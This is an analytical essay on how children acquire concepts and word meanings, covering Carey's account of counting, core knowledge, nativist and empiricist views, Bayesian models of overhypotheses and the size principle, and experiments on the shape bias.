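Carey's account of counting is the best-known attempt to show in detail how a child could learn a concept that her initial concepts can't express. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. A child at the next stage hands over one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for three or five. Over many months she learns what "two" means, then "three", and sometimes "four". Soon after that, she can give any number that she can count to.

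According to Carey, the number words begin as placeholders, symbols whose only meaning for the child is their order in the list. The child also has innate abilities to track up to three or four individual objects and to estimate larger amounts, but neither ability represents exactly seven. She first matches "one", "two" and "three" to small sets. Then she notices that taking one step along the list goes with adding one object to the set, and she extends this to the rest of the list, so "seven" comes to mean one more than six. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after Quine.

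Critics have charged that this is circular. To notice that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before, the child seems to need the thought "one more than any number", which is the principle she was supposed to be learning. Georges Rey argued in 2014 that children must already be able to express the number concepts, and that Carey explains only how the concepts come into use. Lance Rips and colleagues had raised a different difficulty in 2006, a version of Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. The first few number words fit many number systems. For example, the list might start again after twelve, as the hours on a clock do, so that "one" also named the thirteenth thing. A child who has matched only three words to sets has no evidence against this.

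Rey's charge assumes that a child already has any concept she could build. But a child who can track three objects and recite a list, and has not connected the two, cannot yet think about exactly seven things, so she has changed substantially when she can. The objection from Rips and colleagues is harder to answer. It shows that the child needs a bias towards number systems that never loop, though a general preference for simple rules might be enough. Rule and Piantadosi note that Carey does not specify which analogies between the list and the sets a child can consider. Without that, we cannot tell how much of the result was there at the start, so her account is incomplete, though not circular.

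### Core knowledge

Spelke classes the ability to represent objects and the rough sense of number as core knowledge. Scientific American's *Starting from the Beginning* describes core knowledge systems as mechanisms, shared by humans and other animals, that appear early in childhood and persist in adults. In *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke argues for six such systems, which represent objects, places, number, shapes, agents and their goals, and people as social partners. Each works largely independently and responds automatically to its own kind of input. She thinks humans develop concepts that other animals lack because language later lets children combine what these systems represent.

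To learn words by association, a child must first divide a scene into objects, such as a bat and a ball, and experiments with infants bear on this ability. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod that moved back and forth behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the infants had lost interest, they removed the block and showed the infants either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that the pieces surprised them and that they had seen the moving ends as one object. When the rod had stayed still behind the block, infants showed no such preference.

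By four months, however, infants have already had a lot of visual experience. Alan Slater and colleagues tested newborns on a similar display in 1990, and the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two separate pieces. Later experiments that used a different kind of motion did find signs of completion in newborns. Chicks provide a cleaner test because experimenters can control everything they see. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a partly hidden triangle as their companion, and the chicks afterwards preferred a complete triangle to a fragment. So a brain can treat the visible parts of an object as one thing after very little visual experience, but it is less certain that human brains do so at birth.

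Spelke resists adding many more innate concepts, partly because newborns show no sign of them. She also thinks they would make learning harder, a problem she calls the curse of a compositional mind. If concepts combine freely, a larger stock produces far more hypotheses to consider. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, not counting larger combinations.

### The unlearned base

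Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree with Spelke about the six areas but think it is wrong to frame the dispute around the number of core systems or whether any concepts are innate. Some philosophers call a representation a concept only if it combines freely with all others, which Spelke's core representations do not. It would be odd to conclude that her theory is therefore not nativist.

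Margolis and Laurence propose asking about the acquisition base, which is all the unlearned psychological structures from which a person ultimately acquires every concept. For an empiricist, the base consists largely of sensory and motor representations and general ways of learning. For a nativist (they prefer "rationalist"), it also includes abstract representations and ways of learning that are specific to a domain. A theorist could therefore hold that children learn every animal concept, such as zebra, and still be a nativist if the learning depends on an unlearned mechanism specific to animals. The line between the two sides is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because Margolis and Laurence include "attentional biases of various kinds" among the things that a rationalist base might contain, and Samuelson and McMurray, who are empiricists, also assume that children start with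 attentional biases. The two sides differ over whether those biases are specific to a subject matter, which is a matter of degree.

Margolis and Laurence deny that the curse of a compositional mind is a reason to keep the innate base small. They argue that a learner with only sensory concepts can also go on combining them forever without reaching the right hypothesis. This point stands, since a small stock of concepts does not protect a learner from useless hypotheses and can put useful ones out of reach. They also argue that adults cope well with far more concepts than infants have. This comparison is weaker, because adults have had decades to learn which combinations are worth considering. Margolis and Laurence also think that Spelke gives infants too little to learn number from, and would add an innate system that represents exactly one, two and three.

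Margolis and Laurence make their case for a rich innate base in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), which combines seven arguments into an inference to the best explanation. No single argument has to prove the conclusion, as long as a rationalist account explains the whole body of evidence better than its rivals. In *In Defense of Nativism*, they deny that either side deserves a presumption in its favor, so they reject the idea that empiricism should win any tie because it assumes less. Three of the seven arguments show how varied the evidence is.

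One argument for built-in concepts is that a learner must be able to represent some things before any evidence can help her. An example is the thought that something could have happened but did not. A child perceives only what does happen, so she cannot perceive patterns in what might have happened. Margolis and Laurence argue that without some initial grasp of possibility, she could not form the concept and would see no point in trying. An empiricist could answer that any learner who makes predictions already represents events that fail to occur. For example, a child who expects to hear "dog" and hears nothing has registered an absence. That may be a starting point, but she can register that a prediction was false without thinking that it could have been true. Nobody has shown convincingly how a child could get from one to the other using only general ways of learning.

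Another argument comes from animals, which experimenters can deprive of experience in ways that would be unthinkable with children. If an animal closely related to us develops a representation without the relevant experience, the human version may well be unlearned too. In a study published in 2008, Yoichi Sugita raised monkeys for between six months and two years without letting them see a face. When first tested, they looked longer at faces than at other objects and could tell one face from another. But Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues, who also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, reported in 2017 that the monkeys had not developed the usual face-selective areas of the brain and looked more at hands than at faces. The two results are difficult to reconcile, so the argument depends heavily on the details of each experiment. It is also less useful for concepts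 that only humans have.

The third argument is from the way the brain is wired. In *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, Laurence and Margolis (2015) argue that the brain's plasticity, its capacity to reorganise itself, does not undermine concept nativism, although it is often thought to favour empiricism. In one example of plasticity, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part began to respond to visual patterns. Findings on people blind from birth help to explain Laurence and Margolis's view. In 2009 Bradford Mahon and colleagues reported that regions at the back of the brain, which in sighted people respond differently to living and non-living things, show a similar division in people who have never seen either. Visual experience cannot have produced this division, but other experience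 might have, and people could inherit a pattern of connections between regions rather than anything as specific as a concept of living things.

### Markman's assumptions about words

Even a child with Spelke's six systems would still face Quine's puzzle about what a word refers to. Markman argued in *Categorization and Naming in Children* (1989) that children narrow down the possibilities with three assumptions:

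- The whole-object assumption is that a new word applied to a thing names the whole thing, and not a part of it, its material or its colour.
- The taxonomic assumption is that a word covers things of the same kind, and not things that merely go together. "Dog" extends to other dogs but not to bones and leads.
- The mutual exclusivity assumption, which blocking resembles, is that each thing has only one name.

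The assumptions can correct one another. If a child who knows "cup" hears someone say "handle" while pointing at a cup, the whole-object assumption suggests that the word means the whole cup. Mutual exclusivity counts against this meaning because the cup already has a name, so the child looks for another, such as a part of the cup. Without mutual exclusivity, the whole-object assumption would prevent her from learning words for parts and colours.

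Markman thought that children need such limits because learning words without them would be hopeless. In the traditional account of concept learning, the learner considers possible meanings, checks each against new examples and discards those that fail. Young children are poor at such systematic testing, yet they learn words quickly and often from a few examples. Even an ideal learner would have too many possibilities to test. The eight toys varied in three features and allowed 256 categories. Things that vary in twenty such features come in 1,048,576 combinations, and the number of possible categories is 2 raised to that power. Each label halves the number of remaining categories, so a learner with no bias would need more than a million labels, one for every combination, to settle on one category.

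This is a strong argument that children have biases of some sort, but it gives less support to these three in particular. Attention to whatever is moving or newly in view could also exclude most candidate meanings. The assumptions also cannot be absolute, since a dog is also an animal and a pet, and bilingual children learn two names for nearly everything. Markman treated them as defaults that other evidence can override, so they are closer to strong priors than to prohibitions. She also left their origin open. The argument requires a child to have the assumptions by the time she is learning words quickly, in about her second year. By then the child already knows some words, and if she could learn those slowly without the assumptions, she could have learned the assumptions from them.

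## The case for constraints that are learned

Children could learn a strong constraint about shape from their first words. A child who knows "ball", "cup" and "spoon" has three names that each cover things of roughly one shape and many colours. She could conclude that names for objects usually work this way. If she does, then when she hears a strange gadget called a "zup", she will extend the word to gadgets of the same shape, even if their colour and texture differ. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

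People who hold this view agree with nativists that fast learning needs strong constraints, and with empiricists that experience can supply many of them, though not necessarily all. Kemp (2007), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, holds that some constraints are innate and others are "almost certainly learned". The view has two main versions. Linda Smith and her colleagues explain the learning as a gradual training of attention, while Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum explain it as statistical inference at several levels of abstraction.

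### Training attention

Smith and colleagues start from the finding that when a cue has regularly accompanied something that mattered, the cue alone comes to draw adults' attention to that thing, usually without their noticing. They propose that children learn in the same way which properties matter for names. Solid artefacts are mostly named by shape, substances such as sand by material, and animals by several similarities at once. After enough examples, solidity draws a child's attention to shape, and a pair of eyes draws it to several properties together. Grammar can also act as a cue, since "a" usually comes before the name of a countable thing and "some" before the name of a substance.

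If this is right, the biases should strengthen as vocabulary grows. Smith and colleagues pooled results from many experiments in their own laboratories. The more names for artefacts a child could say, the more consistently she extended a new name for a solid thing by shape (a correlation of 0.60). The correlation was 0.59 between names for substances and extension by material, and 0.70 between names for animals and extension by multiple similarities. But these correlations could also arise if children who already attend to the right property learn more names, or if vocabulary and the biases both increase with age.

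Comparing languages avoids some of this difficulty, because children don't choose which language they grow up with. English grammar separates countable things from substances, which Japanese grammar does not do systematically. But Japanese has one verb for saying that an animate thing is somewhere (*iru*) and another for an inanimate thing (*aru*). When they extend new names, children learning English distinguish solids from substances earlier and more sharply than children learning Japanese, who are earlier and sharper in distinguishing things with eyes from things without them. Hanako Yoshida and Smith also showed children an object with protrusions that could be legs or wires. Japanese-speaking children were more likely than English-speaking children to see legs rather than wires.

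Yoshida and Smith then tried to produce the English pattern in Japanese-speaking children. For four weeks they taught some of the children new names along with artificial markers that worked like "a" and "some". These children became better than the others at extending names for solid things by shape and names for substances by material. They did so with entirely new things, even when the experimenters left out the markers.

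The last result is the opposite of what the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. Under that rule, cues that always occur together share the credit, so solidity alone should be a weaker cue for a child who has heard the marker than for one who has not. Smith and colleagues therefore add that cues which occur together also strengthen one another. This addition is reasonable, but cues in their account now both compete with and support one another, and they need to specify when each effect will be stronger. The results are also compatible with a common starting point, since children learning either language attend to the shape of solid things.

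### Goodman's bags of marbles

The second version takes its central idea from Goodman. Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. She then draws a black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but here she can be fairly confident that the rest are black too. She has learned from the earlier bags that each bag contains marbles of one colour. This is an overhypothesis, a generalisation about categories in general. It applies even to colours she has not seen, so if the first marble from another bag is green, she should expect the others to be green. The shape bias has the same form, with words in place of bags and shapes in place of colours.

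Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could infer an overhypothesis and use it at the same time. Their model has three levels:

- At the lowest level, each category has a feature distribution, θ, which gives the proportion of its members that have each shape. For "ball", nearly all of it is on round.
- At the middle level, these distributions come from a Dirichlet prior, which assigns probabilities to possible sets of proportions. It depends on β, the average proportion of each shape across all categories, and on a concentration, α. If α is small, each category has nearly all its members in one shape. If α is large, every category has much the same mixture of shapes.
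- At the top level, there is a prior over α and β themselves. It treats all values of β as equally likely and mildly favours small values of α.

The learner sees only the objects and which category each belongs to, and infers θ, α and β from them. For given values of α and β, one example of a category with shape *s* implies that

P(next member has shape *s*) = (1 + αβₛ) / (1 + α)

Suppose there are ten equally likely shapes, so that βₛ is 0.1. At a concentration of 0.01, the probability is 1.001/1.01, or about 0.99, so one example settles the shape of the category. At a concentration of 10, it is 2/11, or about 0.18, which is little more than the 0.10 the learner assigned before seeing any examples. She would need ten matching examples in a row to reach 0.55.

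The learner does not know the concentration in advance, but she can infer it from other categories. Suppose she has seen two members of each of four categories, and the members of each pair share a shape. The probability of four matches is about 0.96 if the concentration is 0.01, and about 0.001 if it is 10, so the matches are almost 900 times more probable under the lower value. If the members of each pair differ in colour, those differences are about 70 million times more probable under the higher value. She can therefore learn from eight objects that shape is a good guide to the category and colour is not. (The full model considers every possible concentration, not just these two.) Smith and her colleagues had used a set of eight objects like this to train toddlers to show a shape bias early. When Kemp and colleagues gave the same set to their model, it also favoured shape for new categories.

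The model implies that a teacher with 64 marbles to show can best teach that bags are uniform by drawing two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags would make the learner certain about those two but leave her unsure about the rest. Drawing one from each of 64 bags would teach her nothing about uniformity, because she would never see two marbles from the same bag.

Adults seem to reason with overhypotheses. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues reported asking people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned, but not that most were obese, and often explained that members of a tribe vary in weight but not in skin colour. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 invented tribes that fitted this pattern. After one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model's expected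 proportion of brown-skinned members was 0.99. It was 0.75 in a version with a fixed concentration, which could not learn from the earlier tribes.

A child also needs to know when a bias applies, since a preference for shape would mislead her about sand. Kemp and colleagues extended the model to sort categories into kinds, each with its own concentrations. The model inferred the number of kinds, starting from a prior that favours having few. If four categories already belong to one kind, the prior probability that a fifth will join them is 89 per cent. Given two examples from each of two object categories and two substance categories, the model separated objects from substances. It then extended names for new solid things by shape and names for new non-solid things by material, as children do.

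The two accounts need not conflict, because Kemp and colleagues describe what a learner should conclude from the evidence and leave open how a brain might do it, while Smith and colleagues describe a process. But they make different predictions in at least two cases. In one, toddlers who had the same training without names for the objects did not go on to favour shape in new categories. Kemp and colleagues' model gives names no special role, so it predicts that these toddlers would favour shape too, provided they knew which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the toddlers may not have known this.

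Smith's account also requires children to learn particular categories before generalising from them, whereas in the model the general lesson can come first. Suppose a learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs are mixed. She can be fairly sure that bags in general are mixed, although two marbles are weak evidence about any one bag. Kemp and colleagues suggest that children might similarly learn that objects are cohesive, bounded and rigid before they know much about any particular object, and that such knowledge might look innate only because children acquire it so early.

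This is a fair warning against concluding that knowledge is innate because it appears early, as defenders of core knowledge sometimes do. However, it is only a possibility so far, and it is hard to apply to the chicks that completed a partly hidden triangle, because they had seen very few objects from which to infer anything about objects in general.

### The size principle

A shape bias does not determine how broadly a word applies. If someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If they then call three more Dalmatians feps, most people would suspect that the word means Dalmatian, because if it meant dog, it would be an unlikely coincidence that all the examples were Dalmatians. A learner who only eliminates hypotheses would gain nothing from the new examples, since they are consistent with all three meanings. A simple tally of associations wouldn't help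 either, since every fep so far has been both a dog and a Dalmatian.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, turn this intuition into a rule that they call the size principle. They assume that examples are random draws from the things the word covers. If a hypothesis *h* includes all *n* examples, then

P(examples | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ

and if *h* leaves any of them out, the probability is zero. Suppose Dalmatians are a tenth as numerous as dogs. One Dalmatian then favours the narrower meaning by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1.

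The learner multiplies these odds by her prior odds. Suppose she first thinks "fep" is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". After one example, "dog" is still ahead by 2 to 1, so she gives a Labrador about a 67 per cent chance of being a fep. After three examples, "Dalmatian" is ahead by 50 to 1 and the Labrador's chance falls to about 2 per cent, even though nobody has corrected her or shown her anything that is not a fep.

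However, the size principle cannot replace a prior. If the three named daxes among the eight toys are random draws from the category, and the learner gives all 256 possible categories equal priors, each of the other five toys has a probability of about 35 per cent of being a dax. This is lower than the 50 per cent she would assign if she ignored how the teacher chose the examples, but it is the same for all five, so the small red square toy is still no more likely to be a dax than the other four. Xu and Tenenbaum make the general point that, with equal priors over every possible category, the best hypothesis is always the one that contains only the examples.

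They tested their account on 22 adults and two groups of 36 children aged three and four. A puppet who spoke another language wanted help finding all the objects with a given name, such as "fep", among 24 animals, vegetables and vehicles. The examples were either one object or three objects that varied in how similar they were. In the second experiment with children, the experimenter named the single object three times so that they heard the word equally often in both conditions. The table gives the percentage of each type of object that people accepted in the adult experiment and in this second children's experiment.

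| Examples | Same narrow kind (such as Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one object | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Adults, three of one narrow kind | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Children, one object named three times | 96 | 40 | 17 |
| Children, three of one narrow kind, each named once | 94 | 6 | 0 |

Both groups also generalised more widely when the examples were more varied. When the examples were three different kinds of animal, for instance, adults accepted 87 per cent of the objects in the same broad category and children accepted 62 per cent.

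After a single example, adults were much more likely than children to extend the word to an everyday category such as "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum's model matched the adults' answers almost perfectly when everyday categories were made ten times more probable in its prior, but it did not need this change to fit the children's answers. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the preference for everyday categories may develop as people learn how others use words, which would make it another learned constraint.

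### Disputes over the experiments

Later experiments mostly confirm that people narrow a word's meaning after several similar examples, but researchers disagree about why. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued in *Learning words in space and time* that ordinary attention and memory are responsible. Three Dalmatians side by side are easy to compare, and comparison makes their shared details stand out. When adults saw the examples one at a time, the narrowing disappeared, an effect of timing that the size principle doesn't explain.

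*Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (Goldberg, Emberson and Treves, 2015) then found the narrowing with both kinds of timing in an online experiment with 511 people. *Still suspicious* reports 12 further studies and attributes the disagreement mainly to the order of the trials, not to timing. This removes the result most damaging to Xu and Tenenbaum's account, though their account doesn't explain why the order of trials should matter either.

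Another failed prediction of the Bayesian model is harder to dismiss. The model predicts that children who know more about the categories will narrow a word's meaning more after three similar examples. *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2014) found that these children generalised more broadly instead. *Learning words in space and time* (Jenkins, Penny and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model of how attention and memory unfold over time fits the results better than a Bayesian one.

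The best evidence for the Bayesian explanation comes from changing who chooses the examples. In a separate study, Xu and Tenenbaum had an experimenter name three similar objects for one group of children. For another group, the experimenter named only the first object and offered a sticker to any child who could find two more. Those children chose similar objects, and the experimenter confirmed their choices. The examples were essentially the same, but in the second case a child who did not know the word had picked two of them, so it was no coincidence that they were alike. As the model predicts, the second group generalised the word more broadly, and so did adults in the same position.

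If people only compared the objects, the groups would not differ. Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and found the same effect overall, but smaller than in the original. So people seem to take how examples came about somewhat into account, though probably less than the first results suggested. Attention and memory may still cause part of the narrowing.

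### What the modellers supply

A nativist could accept all of these results and point to what the modellers built in by hand. Kemp and colleagues represented every object in their model by its shape, colour, texture and size, so the model did not have to learn that objects have shapes, or to recognise an unfamiliar shape as a shape. They also built in the three levels and the rules that connect them.

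Xu and Tenenbaum supplied even more, building their model's hypotheses from similarity ratings by the adults in the first experiment. These adults had just done the word-learning task and were told to rate the objects on whatever had mattered to them in it. Xu and Tenenbaum used the same ratings to build the hypotheses for modelling the children. The model's success is therefore evidence about how people choose between candidate categories, but not about where the candidates come from.

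Goodman's puzzle applies to features just as it did to associative cues. We could define a new feature as a thing's shape if someone examines it before 2050 and its texture if nobody does. This feature fits the evidence as well as shape does, and the model excludes it only because nobody put it on the list of features.

Kemp and colleagues concede much of this. They write that overhypotheses do not come "out of thin air", and that someone has to specify the prior at the top and the links between levels. They define a hypothesis space as every state of knowledge a learner could reach from any possible experience, so their learner never moves outside the space it started with. They therefore grant Fodor's claim that starting materials limit what anyone can learn, but not his claim that those materials must include a concept for nearly every word.

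They reply that the assumptions they build in are simpler and more general than the constraints those assumptions explain. An ordinary Bayesian model could make the same predictions about categories, but someone would have to give it a very complicated prior directly. In the hierarchical model, that prior follows from two simple priors, neither of which involves shape, and changing the average concentration assumed at the top makes little difference to the results. If the top level still looks too specific to be innate, a theorist can add another level above it.

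This answers the objection about priors well, because the same mathematics applies to marbles, tribes and toys and so isn't specific to words. It only partly answers the objection about features. A learner can start with a long list of irrelevant features and still rule them out. If she tracked 10,000 of them, each with ten equally likely values, about one would match in all four pairs of objects by chance, and a few more categories would almost certainly rule it out. But no number of categories seen before 2050 can rule out a contrived feature that coincides with shape until then. The learner needs an unlearned preference for ordinary features over contrived ones, which the model does not explain.

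It is less clear whether the levels must also be built in. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models, which learn by predicting the next word, on made-up sentences in which each noun went with one shape. The models always preferred the right shape to a wrong one for nouns they had seen, but scored only 50 to 52 per cent on new nouns, where chance was 50. Kemp's model recovered the regularity from the same sentences. This difference is weak evidence that the levels must be built in, because the new-noun test, as Cacioli describes it, gives no example of the category before the model has to choose a shape. Even a learner with a perfect shape bias would have to guess. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also cite networks that acquired Bayesian priors through training.

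The children in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments also treated one object named three times differently from three similar objects named once each. They were apparently counting objects, not just how often they heard a word with a certain appearance. To do this, a child must be able to tell whether an object is the same one as before or only a similar one. Spelke would attribute this ability to core knowledge of objects. But children have had plenty of time to learn it by the age of three, so these experiments cannot establish whether it is innate.

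## Whether the shape bias is learned

Children begin to show a reliable shape bias at around age two, when they already know some nouns. The bias is a good test case for whether experience can produce a constraint on word meanings, because psychologists can try to teach it early to children who do not yet have it.

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones introduced the standard task in 1988. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax". The child then sees other unfamiliar objects, some with the same shape as the dax and others with the same material or size, and says which of them are also daxes. With only one example, she has to rely on what she already assumes about names. By about age two, children consistently chose the objects with the same shape. They had no such preference when the experimenter gave no name and asked which object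 went with the first one.

Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, review three decades of work on this task, much of it their own. They concede that the early experiments had too few participants by today's standards, and that the results depend on exactly how the experimenter asks the question. They still consider the bias robust, and most of their opponents agree.

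Researchers disagree about what causes the shape bias. Smith and her colleagues hold that learning their first nouns trains children to attend to shape whenever they hear a name. Others, including Susan Carey, Elizabeth Spelke and Paul Bloom, think that children take a noun to name a kind of object, and rely on shape because it is usually a good clue to the kind.

### Training toddlers to attend to shape

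If children learn the shape bias from names, teaching them suitable names should produce it earlier than usual. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested this with sixteen 17-month-olds, half of whom received training. Once a week for seven weeks, the trained children played with four pairs of objects named "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The objects in each pair had the same name and shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The child, a parent and the experimenter played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out an object of another shape that matched one of the pair in colour and the other in texture, said "Oh, that's not a zup", and put it away.

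In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a zup and asked for another from three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. In the ninth week, the names, shapes, colours and textures were all new. The trained children had learned something about names in general from only eight objects, since they chose by shape on 70 per cent of the trials with new names, compared with 34 per cent for the untrained children and 33 per cent expected from guessing.

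The trained children also seemed to learn more words at home. Parents filled in a standard vocabulary checklist in the first and eighth weeks, and reported an average gain of 41.4 object names for the trained children, against 13.8 for the untrained children. The groups did not differ in how many other words they gained, as one would expect if attention to shape helps mainly with names for objects. But with eight children in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 45 extra names.

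Parents of the trained children might also have started naming more things at home after watching the experimenter do it. The second experiment addressed this with 24 more children, split into three groups of eight that each had six weekly sessions. One group repeated the original training. Another played with the same pairs but heard no names, only remarks such as "here is one, here is another". For the third group, the experimenter rearranged the eight objects so that two pairs matched in colour and two in texture, and named them as before.

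The table gives the percentage of choices by shape in both experiments, except where it says otherwise.

| Training | New objects, practised categories | New objects, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: shape categories with names | 88 | 70 |
| Experiment 1: none | 36 | 34 |
| Experiment 2: shape categories with names | 66 | 65 |
| Experiment 2: shape categories without names | 62 | 32 |
| Experiment 2: colour and texture categories with names | 67 (by colour or texture) | 34 |

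All three groups in the second experiment learned the categories they had practised, but only the children who had heard names for shape categories extended new names by shape. Their reported vocabularies also grew faster. By the fifth session they knew more object names than the colour-and-texture group, and by the seventh, more than the group that heard no names. Parents in the colour-and-texture group had heard just as much naming, so encouragement at home is unlikely to explain the difference. But a parent's checklist is an indirect measure of what a child can say, and the groups were again small.

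The training included counterexamples as well as named objects. Over seven weeks, a child would have seen an object that was "not a zup", or not a wif, dax or lug, about 28 times. Each time, she could learn that the right colour or texture was not enough for the name. No group heard the names without counterexamples, so the study does not show how much they contributed. Kemp and colleagues' Bayesian model learned to favour shape from a similar set of objects without counterexamples, but toddlers might need more help than the model did.

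Kucker and colleagues cite two later training studies, from 2002 and 2010, that also reported faster growth in children's noun vocabulary. Larissa Samuelson co-wrote both, as well as the original study, so they are not independent replications. An independent replication with larger groups would be valuable, because it is surprising to claim that four invented categories can speed up vocabulary growth outside the laboratory.

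Even if the results hold up, they show only that children can learn the bias this way, not that they normally do. Smith and colleagues point out that their categories were unusual because they were perfectly organised by shape. Children's everyday categories are messier, though most of the nouns they learn early name things of similar shape.

The toddlers may also have begun, as Kemp and colleagues' model did, with shape as one of the features they could compare. In a footnote, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their account may seem to require a sense of similarity already organised by shape, a constraint that would precede the learning. They reply that in computer simulations, learning categories can itself divide a vague overall similarity into separate dimensions. They take this to show that the process is mathematically possible, but leave open whether it happens in children.

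Training children on colour would help to show whether toddlers favour shape from the start. The colour-and-texture group learned its individual categories about as well as the other groups did, but its four names had no property in common from which to generalise. If another group learned four names that all went with colours, and then extended new names by colour as readily as the trained children extended them by shape, there would be little reason to think that toddlers initially favour shape. Smith and colleagues expect that children could learn any consistent property, and mention that Jones and Smith taught children to extend names for objects with eyes by shape and texture together. This partly supports their view, but shape was still one of the two properties.

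### Vocabulary, age and the combined evidence

In *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues retested the link between vocabulary and the shape bias, this time filming the eyes of children aged 17 to 31 months. Each child handled three unfamiliar objects for a minute. The experimenter then held one up and said, for example, "This is my zup; can you get your zup?" The child could choose an object of the same shape or one of the same material. The 55 children in the main analysis favoured shape overall, and those who could say more nouns tended to favour it more strongly (a modest correlation of 0.32).

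In the films, the children looked equally at the two objects before they heard the name, which counts against a general preference for looking at matching shapes. After they heard it, children who could say more nouns looked sooner at the object they went on to choose, and switched between the objects less. Children with fewer nouns seemed to compare the objects before deciding. This would be expected if practice turns a slow comparison into a habit. But these results do not show whether the nouns or the attention to shape came first, and neither do the correlations with vocabulary in earlier studies or the finding that late talkers and many autistic children do not show the typical bias.

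A meta-analysis combined 486 effects from 71 papers. It was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before they began, which makes it harder to adjust the methods to suit the results. On average, children chose by shape 0.55 standard deviations more than they would have with no preference (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.74). The results varied widely, and about 95 per cent of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. This was also true for solid objects alone, where the average effect was 0.60.

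The meta-analysis found no detectable change in the shape bias with age, from 14 months to over six years. This is weak evidence against the claim that children learn the bias gradually, because only about 12 per cent of the data came from children under two, the age at which the bias is supposed to emerge. Researchers also adapt their tasks to the age of the children, and giving younger children easier tasks could hide a real increase. Vocabulary would be a better measure of experience than age, but the papers reported it for only 38 of the effects.

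The flat trend does not support an innate bias either, because most of the children had been hearing nouns for at least two years. Of the 486 effects, 405 came from English, so the data cannot test well whether different languages produce different biases. The average effect was lower for languages outside the Indo-European family, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Small studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that journals have published positive results more readily than negative ones. Real differences between the studies could also produce this pattern. If publication bias is the cause, it matters more for the dispute about where the shape bias comes from than for whether it exists, because the experiments that distinguish the theories are often small. Even a precise average across many studies of children who already have the bias cannot show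 how they acquired it.

### Objects and substances

Shape is a poor guide to the names of substances, and Quine suspected that young children do not initially distinguish substances from objects. In his view, a toddler uses "mama", "red" and "water" in much the same way, to report that there is more of something around. She does not learn that some words apply to countable things until she masters words such as "a", "another" and "same".

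Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this on two-year-olds who were only beginning to use such words. In some trials, the experimenter named a solid object, such as a copper plumbing fixture, by saying "This is my blicket". The child chose between a plastic fixture of the same shape and several pieces of copper. In others, the experimenter named a pile of some substance, such as hair gel. The child chose between several small piles of the same gel and a single pile of another substance in the original shape.

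The objects in the first experiment had more interesting shapes than the piles, which could have explained why children attended to shape only for objects. In the second experiment, the experimenters therefore used objects with simple shapes, such as pyramids, and arranged most of the substances in elaborate shapes. The results of the second experiment were almost the same. The 24 children with an average age of two chose the match in shape and number on 89 per cent of the object trials, but on only 32 per cent of the substance trials. Children about seven months older chose it on 91 per cent of the object trials and 16 per cent of the substance trials.

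Grammar made no detectable difference. Children did no better when the grammar indicated whether the word named an object or a substance ("a blicket", "some stad") than when it did not ("my blicket", "my stad"). Among the younger children, those who used "a" and plurals more accurately in their own speech were no better at separating the two kinds of trial. In a further experiment, two-year-olds preferred whole objects even when they heard no name, but not strongly enough to explain the results. When 12 children chose something to play with, they took the whole object 65 per cent of the time.

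These experiments are good evidence against Quine's proposal that children learn the distinction from grammar, but much weaker evidence that the distinction is innate. The children were already using words for substances, including "sand" and "toothpaste", and could have noticed that such words apply regardless of shape. The network also learned without grammar to use shape for solids and material for non-solids. To rule out this kind of learning, experimenters would need to find the same pattern in children who knew hardly any names for objects or substances.

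Soja and colleagues considered a simpler explanation of this sort, that children follow shape for solid things and texture for everything else, but objected that it does not explain why the children did so well with objects. In earlier studies, where the alternative was a single whole object of the same material, two-year-olds had chosen by shape much less consistently. In one study they were at chance, and in another slightly older children chose by shape 73 per cent of the time. Soja and colleagues inferred that children know a word like "blicket" names whole objects, and so reject a heap of pieces, but are less sure what makes two whole objects the same kind.

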